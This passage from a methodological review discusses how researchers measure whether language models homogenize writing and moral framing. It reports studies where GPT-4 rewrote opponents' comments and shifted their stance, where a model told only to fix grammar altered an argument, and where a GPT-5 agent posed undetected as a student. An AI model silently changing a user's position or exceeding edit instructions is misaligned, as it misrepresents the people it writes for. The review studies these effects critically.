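Rescaling can also reverse a real effect. Suppose that, in a large collection, centring leaves two AI-assisted stories at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and two unaided stories at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The AI-assisted pair is about seven times closer together. But rescaling moves those two stories to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their cosine is −1, while the unaided pair has a cosine of 0. The AI-assisted stories appear less alike because rescaling has magnified a small difference between two stories close to the average.

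This happened when Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 stories from an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which some writers received story ideas from an AI. Without centring, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than unaided ones under all three embedding models. After centring and rescaling, they appeared less alike under all three. Liu and Shu recovered the original effect by measuring each story's squared distance from the average of its own group, which centring doesn't change.

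### Other platforms and earlier studies

Liu and Shu found the same false signal on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, although text length there moved in the opposite direction. They analysed 575,000 answers posted between 2018 and early 2024. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, DeBERTa similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. The length placebo jumped by even more, 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. The average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. After they accounted for length, no model showed that the technical sites had become more uniform.

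Liu and Shu then examined 31 studies that had used embeddings to measure homogenization. They rated the risk of a length artefact as medium or higher in 6 of the 12 studies that compared periods, but in only 4 of the other 19. As far as they could verify, none of the 12 had adjusted the similarity scores for length. The ratings are their judgements of whether the conditions for an artefact were present, and don't show that any particular result is wrong.

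News events can create a similar confusion. Liu and Shu selected 30 American political events in advance and compared comments from different Reddit threads in the weeks around them. These comments became markedly more alike in the week of an event and the week after, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. Comments within the same thread did not become more alike. The forums had apparently turned to the same subject, without necessarily saying the same things about it. Someone comparing cosines from before and after ChatGPT could therefore mistake the effect of a busy news year for an effect of ChatGPT.

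### Richer vocabulary and more shared phrases

Two measures of wording can also move in opposite directions while indicating the same change. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,262 papers from 44 proceedings of CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, published between 1982 and 2026. It used measures of vocabulary designed to depend less on text length than the type-token ratio does. One of them, MTLD, is roughly how many words a text runs for before its vocabulary starts to repeat. Its median rose by 19 percent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. Yule's K, which is higher when a text relies on a few frequent words, fell by 13 percent. Both changes indicate a more varied vocabulary.

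But the papers also came to share more phrases. From 2009 to 2020, between 0.37 and 0.41 percent of distinct four-word phrases appeared in at least two of the sampled papers. From 2021 to 2025, the figure was between 0.42 and 0.45 percent. The two results are compatible because MTLD measures variety within each paper, while the percentage of shared phrases measures overlap between papers. If ten students handed in the same essay, each copy could have a rich vocabulary even though all ten were identical. Showing that a collection is converging therefore requires comparing its texts with each other.

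This evidence does not justify attributing the shared phrases to LLMs. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was available, and the figure fell back to 0.39 percent in 2026. An earlier version of the series showed a decline in recent years because of a copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020 and varied in frequency from year to year. Kosch and colleagues also had to sample the same number of papers per year, since phrases are more likely to recur in a larger sample. A forum study would need the same precautions, and would first have to remove quoted comments, signatures and automatic moderator messages.

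### Using the measures alongside frame labels

Word-overlap measures are most informative within groups of comments that coders have given the same stance and frame. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) similarly calculates a separate compression ratio for the LLM-written arguments that appeal to each value. If supporters of assisted dying who use the personal-choice frame begin to repeat the same long phrases while conditional entropy stays the same, their wording has converged but the mix of frames has not narrowed. If conditional entropy falls while the phrases remain varied, people are raising the same considerations in their own words, which an overlap measure would miss.

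Researchers don't need to report every measure. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that compression ratios capture much the same information as slower phrase counts. It recommends adding self-repetition, which counts long phrases that recur across texts, and Self-BLEU, which compares each text with the others. Shared phrases can also help a researcher find copied campaign messages or templates, which are worth reading before coding begins. The length placebo takes little extra computation because it reuses embeddings the researcher already has.

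None of these measures identifies a frame, because texts can express the same frame in different words or use the same words within different frames. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, similarly complain that research on LLM outputs often shows how much the outputs have narrowed without showing which topics disappeared. They had to sort keywords into 48 topics to find out which climate solutions LLMs had stopped mentioning.

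The Vendi score can measure framing diversity if the similarity between two comments is 1 when they have the same frame and 0 when they don't. Each eigenvalue is then the share of comments with one frame, and the score equals the effective number of frames. But the researcher has to label the frames before calculating the score.

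## Comparing the questions, arguments and order of texts

Some researchers compare the reasoning in texts instead of the wording. They look at which questions a text answers, which arguments it makes and how it orders them.

### Questions under discussion

A question under discussion is the question that a passage answers, whether or not the text states it. For example, "My father spent his last week in agony" may answer the unstated question "How bad can dying be?" Linguists such as Craige Roberts use these questions to explain how a text progresses, as each passage answers one and leads to another. Broad questions contain narrower ones. Anyone who asks "Should the law allow assisted dying?" will probably also have to ask "Can a dying patient choose freely?"

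Another theory, which goes back to Charles Hamblin, represents a question by the set of its possible answers. The set for "Can a dying patient choose freely?" includes "yes", "no" and "only with safeguards". People who answer "yes" and people who answer "no" disagree about the same question. This makes the theory attractive for studying frames, since a frame largely determines which question needs answering, and a stance depends on the answer.

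### How QUDsim compares two texts

Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDSIM*, combined the two theories in a similarity score. GPT-4o does the reading in four steps:

1. It divides each text into segments that each deal with one topic, without changing or reordering the sentences.
2. It rewrites each segment without names, places and other details.
3. It writes one or two general questions that the rewritten segment answers. One for an obituary might be "What legacy did the individual leave behind?"
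4. It searches the other text for every sentence that directly helps answer each question, and returns an empty list if there are none.

The score from segment S in one text to segment T in the other is an average over the questions from S:

score(S → T) = average of (answering sentences in T / answering sentences in the whole text that contains T)

Suppose S produces two questions. Four sentences in the other text answer the first, and two of those sentences are in T. Only one sentence answers the second, and it is also in T. The score from S to T is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. If the score from T to S is 0.50, QUDsim is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60.

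The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. This matters because a passing remark gets a full score if no other sentence in its text answers the question. A comment mostly about hospital costs may mention pain once and so answer a question about pain, but a comment about pain probably won't answer a question about costs.

Namuduri and colleagues count two segments as aligned if both scores exceed a threshold of 0.20. The order of the segments makes no difference at this stage. To study order, the researchers look for runs of aligned segments, which they call discourse templates. If segments 3 and 4 of one text align with segments 7 and 8 of another, the texts share a template of length two.

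### Can matched questions reveal a shared frame?

Here are three invented comments on assisted dying. A supporter writes, "It's her life, so nobody else should decide when she has had enough." An opponent writes, "A patient worn down by depression isn't really deciding for herself." Another supporter writes, "No drug could touch my father's pain in his last week." A measure of framing should match the first two comments, which both treat the issue as one of personal choice, but not the third, which is about pain.

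Each comment is a single segment, so the score depends only on whether each comment answers the other's questions. That depends on which question GPT-4o writes for the comment about her life.

| Possible question | Does the comment about depression answer it? | Does the comment about pain answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the writer hold this view? | Yes | Yes |
| Whose decision would it really be? | Yes | No |
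| Why should nobody overrule the patient? | No | No |

"Why does the writer hold this view?" is so broad that nearly every argument answers it, so a varied debate would look uniform. "Why should nobody overrule the patient?" assumes the supporter is right, so an opponent with the same frame doesn't answer it. Only "Whose decision would it really be?" gives the right result. The question GPT-4o writes for the comment about depression must be equally well chosen, because the comparison runs in both directions.

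QUDsim's matching rule therefore allows texts with opposing stances to match, but it doesn't ensure that matched texts share a frame. Overly broad questions seem the greater danger. The prompt specifies high-level questions with minimal detail, and in one example QUDsim aligned two story passages that gave somewhat different reasons for keeping a secret from the public. That match suits a measure of structure, but in a moral debate the same rule could match an argument about suffering with one about choice simply because both give reasons.

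Researchers could reduce this risk by writing a list of questions in advance, with at least one for each frame, and recording which ones each comment answers. They would still have to check the matches on pairs of comments that share a frame but take opposite stances, and on pairs that share a stance but use different frames. Namuduri and colleagues didn't test the method on moral arguments.

### What QUDsim found

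Their corpus had 100 texts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 90 obituaries, short stories and blog posts, half of them from slightly altered prompts. One prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA explains to the president why it's a secret that the Earth is flat. In a variant, the secret was that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system. The ten human texts were *New York Times* obituaries and stories from Reddit.

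To test QUDsim, six linguistics students searched the texts by hand for answers to questions that GPT-4o had written, which produced labels for 3,584 pairs of segments. QUDsim had the highest F1 against these labels, at 0.38, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-4o as direct judges of similarity, 0.30 for shared single words, 0.29 for embedding cosine and 0.25 or less for longer shared phrases. On obituaries, however, shared words had both higher precision than QUDsim (0.51 against 0.35) and higher recall (0.57 against 0.43). The test also favours QUDsim, because the students used GPT-4o's questions and the researchers aligned segments by QUDsim's own rule. It measures how well GPT-4o finds answers, but gives little evidence of whether the questions were good.

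The models' obituaries of different people were more alike in structure than the newspaper's, and the models' texts generally resembled one another more than they resembled human texts. On average, a text by Claude and one by GPT-4o shared 1.2 templates of length two. A model's text and a human text shared 0.9 for Claude, 0.4 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for Gemini.

Length may explain some of this difference. The human texts averaged 1,216 words and about ten segments, while the models' averaged 455 words and about six. If all six segments of a model's text align with different segments of a ten-segment human text, the aligned shares are 1.0 and 0.6. The score is their harmonic mean, 0.75, while two six-segment texts can score 1.0. Namuduri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and ten human texts are too few to correct for it.

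### Comparing arguments in published debates

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied texts much closer to online moral discussion. They collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which invited writers answered a question in about 350 words. Almost half of the questions had two clear sides. They also collected 448 commissioned replies, typically about 1,150 words long, from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. They left out questions whose answers would probably change within a year, because models with later information might answer them differently.

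GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions, under three conditions:

- **Default:** The model saw only the question and wrote one essay at a time. For the newspaper debates it did this as many times as there were human writers. The researchers then picked one representative main argument per model.
- **Diversified:** The model wrote a whole set of essays at once, with instructions to vary the stance, central claim, supporting arguments and order as much as possible.
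- **Position-guided:** The model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote an essay as that person.

Another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and supporting sub-arguments. It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled them equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. One researcher checked the arguments extracted from 30 essays and found no errors. Two researchers also labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.61 for the four labels and 0.80 for match or no match. The LLM agreed with each of them on match or no match 93 percent of the time.

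### The unique rate

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group, such as the human essays in one debate. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate the expected share of unique arguments in a random sample of fixed size, much as rarefaction does for diversity:

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) Σ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

Here |G| is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that argument i matches, and m is the sample size. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

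Suppose six people write about assisted dying, and two of them make the same main argument. Four of the six arguments, or 67 percent, are unique. Comparing the group with five models requires samples of five people, so m is 5. The four unmatched arguments are unique in every sample that includes them. For each argument in the matching pair, the chance that its partner is left out of the sample is C(4, 4) / C(5, 4), or 1/5. The unique rate is therefore (4 × 1 + 2 × 1/5) / 6, or 73 percent.

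The unique rate can rise when arguments are less evenly spread, so it does not measure diversity the way the effective number of frames does. If three of five models make one argument and the other two make another, the rate is 0 because no argument is unique. If four make the same argument and one differs, the rate is 20 percent.

### What the models wrote by default

The main results for the newspaper debates are below.

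| Percentage | Human | Default | Diversified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments | 65.3 | 3.4 | 45 to 82, depending on model |
| Essays that support the proposition | 49.7 | 56.1 | 49.6 |
| Essays with a strong stance | 76.1 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| Unique sub-arguments where writers share a main argument | 41.0 | 9.1 | 22.9 |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models' representative arguments were for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others argued that standards of hygiene vary between cultures, or that religious purification has a meaning of its own. In the *Boston Review* forums, 78.6 percent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4 percent of the models'. The gap was also large in the six most recent forums (84.0 against 35.6 percent),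 some of which appeared after several models' training data ended, so memorisation of the debates probably doesn't explain it.

The 3.4 percent figure compares one representative argument per model with individual human essays, so it leaves out the variation among each model's own essays. If five groups of people each nominated their most typical argument, those five arguments would probably also overlap more than arguments from five individuals. The result is strong evidence that the models share a default answer, but it doesn't mean that 96.6 percent of their essays repeat one another.

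Kim and colleagues also looked for a possible cause by scoring essays with six automated evaluators. These included reward models, which developers use to train LLMs to give answers that people prefer. All six tended to give higher scores to essays whose main argument appeared in another essay. Training on such scores could push models towards common arguments, though the study didn't test this.

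### More varied arguments, but not the same ones

When asked for diverse essays, the models divided between the two sides almost exactly as people had, and their main arguments became much more varied. The main argument was unique within a model's own set of essays 45 percent of the time for GPT, 53 percent for MiniMax, 58 percent for Claude, 63 percent for DeepSeek and 82 percent for Gemini. The comparable human figure was 61.9 percent. (This differs from 65.3 percent because it uses every essay in a debate instead of samples of up to five.) This is evidence that LLMs can produce varied arguments.

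But a typical model's essays covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50 percent for Claude to 55 percent for Gemini. An argument counts as covered if at least one of the model's essays matches it. All five models together covered 73.9 percent, including 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 percent of those that only one person had made. A set of essays can therefore be very diverse and still leave out many of the arguments people make.

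The paper doesn't report how many of the human arguments a second group of people would have covered, but its figures allow a rough comparison with the models' half. Since 61.9 percent of human main arguments had no match in the rest of the debate, the other writers (just over four on average) reproduced only about 38 percent of them, so the models did rather well. The comparison isn't exact, because the 38 percent is a share of essays while the models' half is a share of distinct arguments, and because editors may have invited people who would say different things.

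A better test would hold back some human texts. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) did this with book reviews, comparing models' reviews with equally large samples of human ones, as *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes. The study also measured whether models and people raised topics in similar proportions, since a model can mention every topic once and still neglect the ones people care about most. Coverage, like diversity, depends on the unit being counted. The best model covered 98 percent of the topics in human reviews, but all the models covered far fewer of the human perspectives, which were combinations of topics within a review.

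Between 48 and 60 percent of each model's diversified arguments matched something a human writer had said. The rest may still be ordinary and reasonable. In a debate about salt shakers in restaurants, three of the five models argued for removing them to reduce sodium consumption. Plenty of people would make that argument, but none of the six human writers did. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a reference set depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them, and that coverage should be paired with a check that people support the viewpoints or find them defensible.

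### Supporting arguments

Essays with the same main argument can support it in different ways. Kim and colleagues studied this in 16 newspaper debates where at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. They found that 41.0 percent of the human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of those in the models' default essays. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. When only equivalent arguments counted, the rates rose to 94.9 and 60.6 percent, but the gap between them was about as large.

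Position guidance didn't remove the gap. When one model wrote as several people, 18.4 percent of its sub-arguments were unique. People also tended to name a particular case, such as flooding from Hurricane Sandy, where the models used general concepts, such as the costs a company's security failures impose on others.

### Why an argument is not a frame

Under the instructions for comparing main arguments, opposing positions always count as different, so "the decision belongs to the patient" and "depressed patients can't decide freely" can't match, although they share a frame. If four writers support a law and one opposes it, the opponent's argument always counts as unique. The default essays favoured the supporting side somewhat more, so some of the difference between people and models may come from stance.

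The LLM may match two texts that support the same position but frame it differently, because its instructions say, "Different framings of the SAME position are equivalent." The instructions also say that arguments for the same position with different central reasons overlap only weakly, so the LLM could plausibly label a plea about pain and a plea about choice as either equivalent or weakly overlapping. A unique rate for main arguments therefore mixes stance with framing.

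Sub-arguments are more useful here because they can match across stances. In 26 two-sided debates, Kim and colleagues compared essays that took strong positions on opposite sides. On average, 12.7 percent of the sub-arguments in a pair of diversified LLM essays matched, compared with 6.5 percent for human pairs. For example, one LLM essay argued that the current rules on doping in sport favour wealthy athletes and nations, and another argued that allowing doping would favour them. Both treat doping as a question of fairness. But between essays on the same side, the models also reused about 1.7 times as many sub-arguments as people did, so the difference across sides may largely be because the models repeat sub-arguments more in general.

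Sub-arguments are also narrower than frames. Under the instructions, sharing a value such as fairness isn't enough for a match. Suppose five opponents of assisted dying write about impatient relatives, hospital budgets, abusive carers, loneliness and poor disability services. All five use the protection frame, but every sub-argument could be unique. To study framing, researchers could label each extracted sub-argument with a frame and calculate conditional entropy.

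### The order of paragraphs

To compare structure, Kim and colleagues had an LLM give each paragraph one or two roles, such as thesis, support, rebuttal, concession or proposal. It also labelled each paragraph as argumentation, exposition, narration or description. The researchers then divided each essay into eight equal parts to see where the labels occurred, and calculated how often one role followed another.

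The models' essays opened with a thesis, moved to support and ended with a proposal more often than human essays did. In the newspaper debates, a proposal followed 29.4 percent of supporting paragraphs in the models' default essays and 12.3 percent in human essays. Another supporting paragraph followed 36.0 percent and 50.5 percent, respectively. Diversified prompts changed this pattern only slightly. Argumentation made up 89.7 percent of the paragraphs in diversified essays but 71.5 percent in human essays, which included more explanation.

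Some patterns in the newspaper debates didn't hold in the longer *Boston Review* essays. People followed one rebuttal with another about twice as often as the models did in the debates, but less often than the models in the essays. The models used the sequence of thesis, support and proposal more often than people did in the debates, but it was rare for both in the essays.

The role labels are the weakest part of the study. Two researchers gave exactly the same roles to only 54.2 percent of 83 paragraphs, and the LLM matched their agreed labels 51.3 percent of the time. Paragraph breaks also affect the results, since a writer who splits one supporting argument into three short paragraphs adds two steps from support to support. The models' essays could differ from people's in average order without being more uniform, because people also had a strong habit, following support with more support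 half the time. To show that the models' essays are more uniform, researchers would need to compare whole sequences between essays, as QUDsim's templates begin to do. Even then, an essay framed around suffering and one framed around choice could follow the same sequence.

### Invited essayists and repeated samples

Texts that answer the same question will overlap to some extent, whoever writes them. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, compared 51,240 stories by five models. Stories by different models were 41 percent closer on a measure of narrative features when they came from the same prompt than when their prompts were only similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticise an earlier claim that LLMs give homogeneous answers. They object that the claim was based on a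 comparison with answers to unrelated prompts and had no human baseline. Kim and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing human and LLM answers to the same questions.

Their human baseline is demanding, however, because editors invited the essayists, who wrote under their own names and brought different professions and experiences to the question. The default essays came from five models that received no such background and answered the same question repeatedly. Position guidance supplied both a background and the main argument, so that condition can't show whether background alone would have produced more varied main arguments. Forum commenters may repeat one another much more than invited essayists do, so comparing them with the essayists' 65.3 percent could make them look homogenized even if none of them had used an LLM. A forum study would therefore need to measure its own human baseline.

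## Experiments in which language models rewrite or join moral arguments

Kim and colleagues compared essays by people with essays by models, so the two sets had different writers. A forum study that compares two years has a similar problem, since both the commenters and their topics may have changed. Experimenters can avoid this by having an LLM edit a text that a person has written. Both versions then have the same original writer and topic, so any difference comes from the editing.

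To tell whether a rewrite changed an argument's stance, its frame or both, researchers have to label stance and frame in the original and the rewrite. Suppose someone writes, "Don't legalise it. My gran would have felt she owed it to us." The table shows four invented edits of this argument.

| Edited version | Frame | Stance | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I oppose legalisation. My grandmother would have felt obliged to die for our sake. | Protection | Against | Wording only |
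| Don't legalise it. Better palliative care would have eased my gran's pain. | Suffering | Against | Frame |
| Legalise it, with checks, so that nobody like my gran feels she owes it to us. | Protection | For | Stance |
| Legalise it. Everyone should decide how their own life ends. | Personal choice | For | Both |

People also change a text when they revise it, so a good experiment compares the LLM's edits with human edits of the same draft.

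### Constructive comments on same-sex marriage and Islam

*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) reports a three-stage study with 465 participants in India and the United States. In the first stage, 234 people read a hostile Reddit thread about either opposition to same-sex marriage or dislike of Islam, and wrote a comment. The researchers asked roughly half of them to make the comment constructive.

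In the second stage, GPT-4 rewrote every comment. The prompt gave the writer's country and stance, set a 100-word limit, and defined constructive comments as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful. Another 51 people wrote two comments each and chose their own instructions for making them constructive. Altogether, this gave 336 pairs of comments.

GPT-4 labelled segments of each comment with Schwartz's basic values, and two researchers checked and corrected the labels (kappa 0.87). The table shows each value's percentage of the labels.

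| Value | All comments, before | All comments, after | Opponents of same-sex marriage, before | Opponents of same-sex marriage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism (equality, tolerance) | 29.6 | 42.7 | 16.9 | 44.5 |
| Benevolence (others' welfare) | 12.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 | 22.7 |
| Security (social order) | 18.2 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| Tradition | 10.0 | 5.0 | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| Conformity | 6.3 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

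The values changed and also became less varied. If the remaining values count as one category, the effective number of values falls from 5.3 to 4.4 across all comments, and from 5.5 to 4.2 among opponents of same-sex marriage.

But stance also changed. The prompt stated the writer's position but didn't tell GPT-4 to keep it. When the values changed in a comment by an opponent of same-sex marriage or Islam, the researchers judged that the stance also moved towards neutral or supportive in 91 percent of cases. The large shifts among opponents therefore combine changes of framing with changes of position.

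One Indian participant argued that marriage is for having children and that same-sex marriage would harm India's heritage. The rewritten version states that many heterosexual couples have no children either, and that legalisation wouldn't necessarily affect the culture. It still discusses children and heritage but takes the opposite side. A coder using issue-specific frames might record a different stance but much the same framing, even though the value labels shift towards equality.

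Comments by supporters kept their stance. Among supporters of same-sex marriage, Benevolence rose from 9.6 to 18.8 percent of the labels, which is the best evidence in these experiments that framing changed while stance stayed the same. It was the only significant change in that group, and comments by supporters of Islam showed no significant change. The rise doesn't mean that supporters' framing became less varied, because Benevolence was fairly rare and its increase may have made the mix of values more even.

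The request for constructive writing probably explains part of the shift. It's hard to write respectfully about a minority without expressing tolerance, which counts as Universalism. Someone who wrote that Islam is prone to violence could hardly meet GPT-4's definition of "constructive" without changing the argument.

The human comments can't show how large this effect was, because people asked to write constructively produced comments much like everyone else's in length, politeness and other linguistic features. When GPT-4 judged 200 random pairs, it chose the supposedly constructive comment only 52 percent of the time. For comparison, it would help to have people rewrite the same comments under GPT-4's definition, and to have GPT-4 rewrite them without being asked to be constructive.

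In the third stage, Shahid and colleagues showed 180 new participants pairs of original and rewritten comments, without revealing how either had been written, and asked which better matched their values. Each participant saw comments by people from their own country who shared their stance. American supporters chose the LLM's version 68.4 percent of the time on same-sex marriage and 75 percent on Islam. Opponents of same-sex marriage chose the human version slightly more often, 56.9 percent of the time in the United States and 52.5 percent in India. These near-even splits are surprising if the rewriting had so often changed the writer's position. Style may be part of the reason, since some participants said they chose the LLM's version because it was better worded.

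### Editing without a request to be constructive

In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) gave more neutral instructions to 12 fairly small open models, including four modified not to refuse requests. The models revised, rewrote or continued 20,980 tweets, Reddit posts and news passages, half of which had no moral content. A classifier then scored every version from 0 to 1 on each of five moral foundations.

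The researchers used two measures. The vertical shift is the average change in the five scores, with extra weight for changes around 0.5, and runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The horizontal shift is the share of the ten possible pairs of foundations that swap order. These are the ranges of the 12 models' averages:

| Task | Vertical shift | Horizontal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
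| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |

When models revised or rewrote a text, the overall strength of its moral language hardly changed. It increased when they continued a text, as might be expected when a model adds new material. Models did not consistently favour any one moral foundation, which is evidence against a general tendency to push every text towards care.

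However, the two shift measures can miss a complete change of moral emphasis, as these invented scores show.

| Version | Authority | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Purity | Vertical shift | Horizontal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | – |
| First edit | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second edit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |

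The first edit turns an argument about authority into one about care. The vertical shift is zero because the rise cancels the fall, and the horizontal shift is small because only one pair swaps order. The second edit barely changes anything, but its horizontal shift is three times as large.

Greco and colleagues also didn't measure stance, so their study is useful evidence about moral emphasis but can't separate reframing from a change of position. Averages across many topics could hide a change that affects only one side of one debate, such as opponents of same-sex marriage no longer appealing to tradition.

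The instruction made a difference. When the researchers told the models to emphasise any moral content they found, seven of the 12 had a vertical shift above 0.5 even when revising. In a small check with GPT-4o, a plain request to rewrite barely changed the average moral scores. These results support the suspicion that the request for constructiveness caused some of the value shift in the comments on marriage and Islam, though the two studies used different models, texts and categories.

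In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a model revised each of 1,375 student essays under three prompts, one of which told it to keep the student's perspective and main arguments. If every version were labeled for stance and frame, this design could show directly how much a model reframes an argument even when told to preserve it.

### Human and LLM revisions of the same essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM edits with human ones. University students had written 86 essays for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and each student had revised the essay after receiving feedback from an expert. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same first drafts with the same feedback, under instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

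The models changed the wording far more than the students did. On a measure where 0 means identical word frequencies, the students' revisions mostly differed from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. When the models were given a general instruction to improve the essay, Claude Haiku's revisions differed by 0.48 on average, and GPT-5 mini's differed by nearly three times as much as the students'. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives.

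The essays' embeddings also moved further than they did in the students' revisions, and mostly in the same direction as one another. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that the essays' meaning converged. But embeddings also depend on wording and text length, so a shared move towards formal, impersonal prose could produce the same pattern. These measurements alone therefore establish only that the wording changed.

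One student favoured self-driving cars but first listed objections, including lost profits in other industries and situations the technology couldn't handle. GPT-5 mini kept the student's stance but narrowed the range of considerations, reducing the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed regulation. Another student wrote that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison but still concluded that America wasn't ready. The researchers write that such changes were frequent, but they support this only with examples. Labelling the stance and frames of all 86 essays before and after editing would show how typical these examples are.

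### Essays by people who could use an LLM

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without an LLM and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated little or none of their text with the model and 27 relied on it heavily.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without access. If 20 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 34 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also cited experts and statistics more often and used about half as many pronouns. They were as satisfied with their essays as people without access were, but said the essays were less creative and less in their own voice.

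The result is consistent with GPT-4's tendency to move opponents' comments towards neutrality, but it doesn't show that the LLM changed anyone's stance. The researchers randomised access to the LLM, but participants decided how much to use it. People without a firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the LLM write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, and asking participants their opinion beforehand would show whether their essays departed from it. The experiment can't isolate a change in framing because it mixes a possible effect on stance with differences between the people who chose to rely on the LLM and those who didn't.

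### What peer reviews treat as important

A peer review's score is something like a stance, and its criteria for judging the paper are something like a frame. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of some 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection tool classed as human-written and one that it classed as LLM-generated.

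An LLM identified the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. Human reviews were 58 percent more likely than LLM-generated ones to criticise a paper's clarity and 32 percent more likely to comment on its relevance. LLM-generated reviews were 136 percent more likely to mention reproducibility and 84 percent more likely to mention scalability (how well a method copes with larger problems).

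The LLM-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. (The paper's abstract calls the difference a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.) The comparison therefore doesn't hold stance constant, and a favourable review may raise different criteria from an unfavourable one. Comparing reviews that gave the same paper the same score would fix this. Without a before-and-after comparison, though, any remaining difference could still come from the reviewers, since those who let an LLM write for them may have had different priorities anyway.

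### An AI participant in a group discussion

An LLM can also influence what people write without editing their text. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) had 217 university students discuss whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In 31 groups, three people talked for ten minutes. The other groups had two people and a GPT-5-based AI posing as a student. The AI was supportive and sought consensus in 29 of these groups, and was contrarian and questioned the others' ideas in the other 33. Most participants didn't realise it was an AI.

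The researchers counted moral words in the people's messages but not the AI's. Words about care made up 8.25 percent of the total with the contrarian AI, 7.84 percent without an AI and 7.25 percent with the supportive one. These figures give little support to Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the contrarian AI modestly broadened moral framing. Care was already by far the most common foundation, so more of it makes the mix less even. If the conclusion were right, it would be evidence against the idea that LLMs always narrow a discussion.

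The statistically significant result also concerns care relative to authority. In the fitted model, authority words fell from about 1.7 percent without an AI to 1.3 percent with the contrarian AI, which accounts for most of the difference. The model's estimates for all five foundations give an effective number of 3.9 without an AI, 3.7 with the contrarian AI and 4.0 with the supportive one. These differences are too small to show a clear change in diversity. A word list would also miss arguments made without moral vocabulary, and 71 percent of the messages contained no moral words.

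Stance didn't change much either. About a fifth of participants chose a different option after the discussion, with no significant difference between conditions. But Jin and colleagues didn't compare moral language among people who held the same position, so the experiment doesn't separate framing from stance.

The AI did seem to keep the groups on topic. Moral themes shifted less between the first and second halves of a discussion in groups with either kind of AI than in human-only groups, possibly because the AI kept people from exploring other considerations. But the human-only groups also had a third person, who may have raised other themes. Comparing the AI groups with groups of only two people would help separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of removing a person.

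## Estimating how much of a corpus language models have modified

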